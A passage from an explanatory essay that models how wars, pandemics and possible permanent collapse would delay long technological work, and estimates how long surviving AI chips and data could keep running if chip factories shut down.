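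In this model, no new shock arrives while people are recovering from the last one. If shocks can also strike then, and each adds its full delay, the average becomes W/(1 − hd), or 250 years instead of 240. The difference grows quickly as hd rises. If a shock came every 20 years and each delayed the work by 20 years, the average would be infinite.

A loss of 20 years per shock is pessimistic by the standards of the last century. None of its major shocks, including two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Great Depression, set technology as a whole back by anything like 20 years. If four shocks a century each delayed progress by two years, 200 years of work would take 216.

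The model also assumes that shocks can only delay progress, although war can speed up the development of technologies that armies want. It keeps h constant, but AI itself may make wars and engineered diseases more or less likely. And it assumes that nobody has to repeat finished work, which would be wrong if a disaster destroyed records or killed the people who knew how to use them.

The most serious omission is a collapse from which people never recover. In that case d is infinite, so any chance of such a collapse, however small, makes the average time infinite. A more useful measure is the chance of finishing the work before one happens. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, that chance would be 99.5 percent for five years of work and 82 percent for 200 years. Nobody can measure the risk, because no such collapse has ever happened to the whole world. The Black Death killed at least a third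 of Europe's people, yet Europeans had the printing press about a century later. But medieval Europe did not depend on worldwide supply chains, and survivors of a modern collapse would find the most accessible coal, oil and ores already used up.

### Would machines outlast their factories?

If a disaster closed every chip factory but left some data centres and power stations working, the existing machines would keep running for a while, and people could ration them. A model with two terabytes of parameters needs about 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. If a million such chips survived and 5 percent failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years and 5,900 after a century, enough for more than 500 copies of the model.

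Expecting a computer to run for a century is far too hopeful, because chips fail faster as they age, and fans, power supplies and disks usually fail sooner. Digital knowledge, including a model's parameters, can last indefinitely only if people keep making new hardware to store it, because disks wear out and someone has to keep copying the data to new ones. Making those disks takes industrial supplies such as helium, which fills most disks of ten terabytes or more, according to Tom's Hardware.

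Brains need food and water but no factories. If a disaster killed nine-tenths of humanity and the number of survivors then grew by 1 percent a year, the population would recover in about 230 years. Human knowledge would be more fragile, since each generation has to learn it again, but people could keep much of it in books, which don't need electricity or spare parts. The computers would help most in the first decades, when people could still use them to learn how to restart industry.

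Survivors could restart chipmaking with something like the chips of the 1980s, which need simpler tools and fewer specialised suppliers than modern ones, and then improve them. They would also know which methods work, so they could avoid many of the original dead ends.

Machines' immunity to germs would give them little advantage in a pandemic today, because people maintain the power grid and replace broken parts. The advantage would be much larger if robots could do this work and also run the chip factories and their suppliers. Processors that grew and repaired themselves, as brains do, would also reduce the dependence on factories. Until engineers develop such robots or processors, artificial intelligence could not last long after a permanent end to chipmaking.
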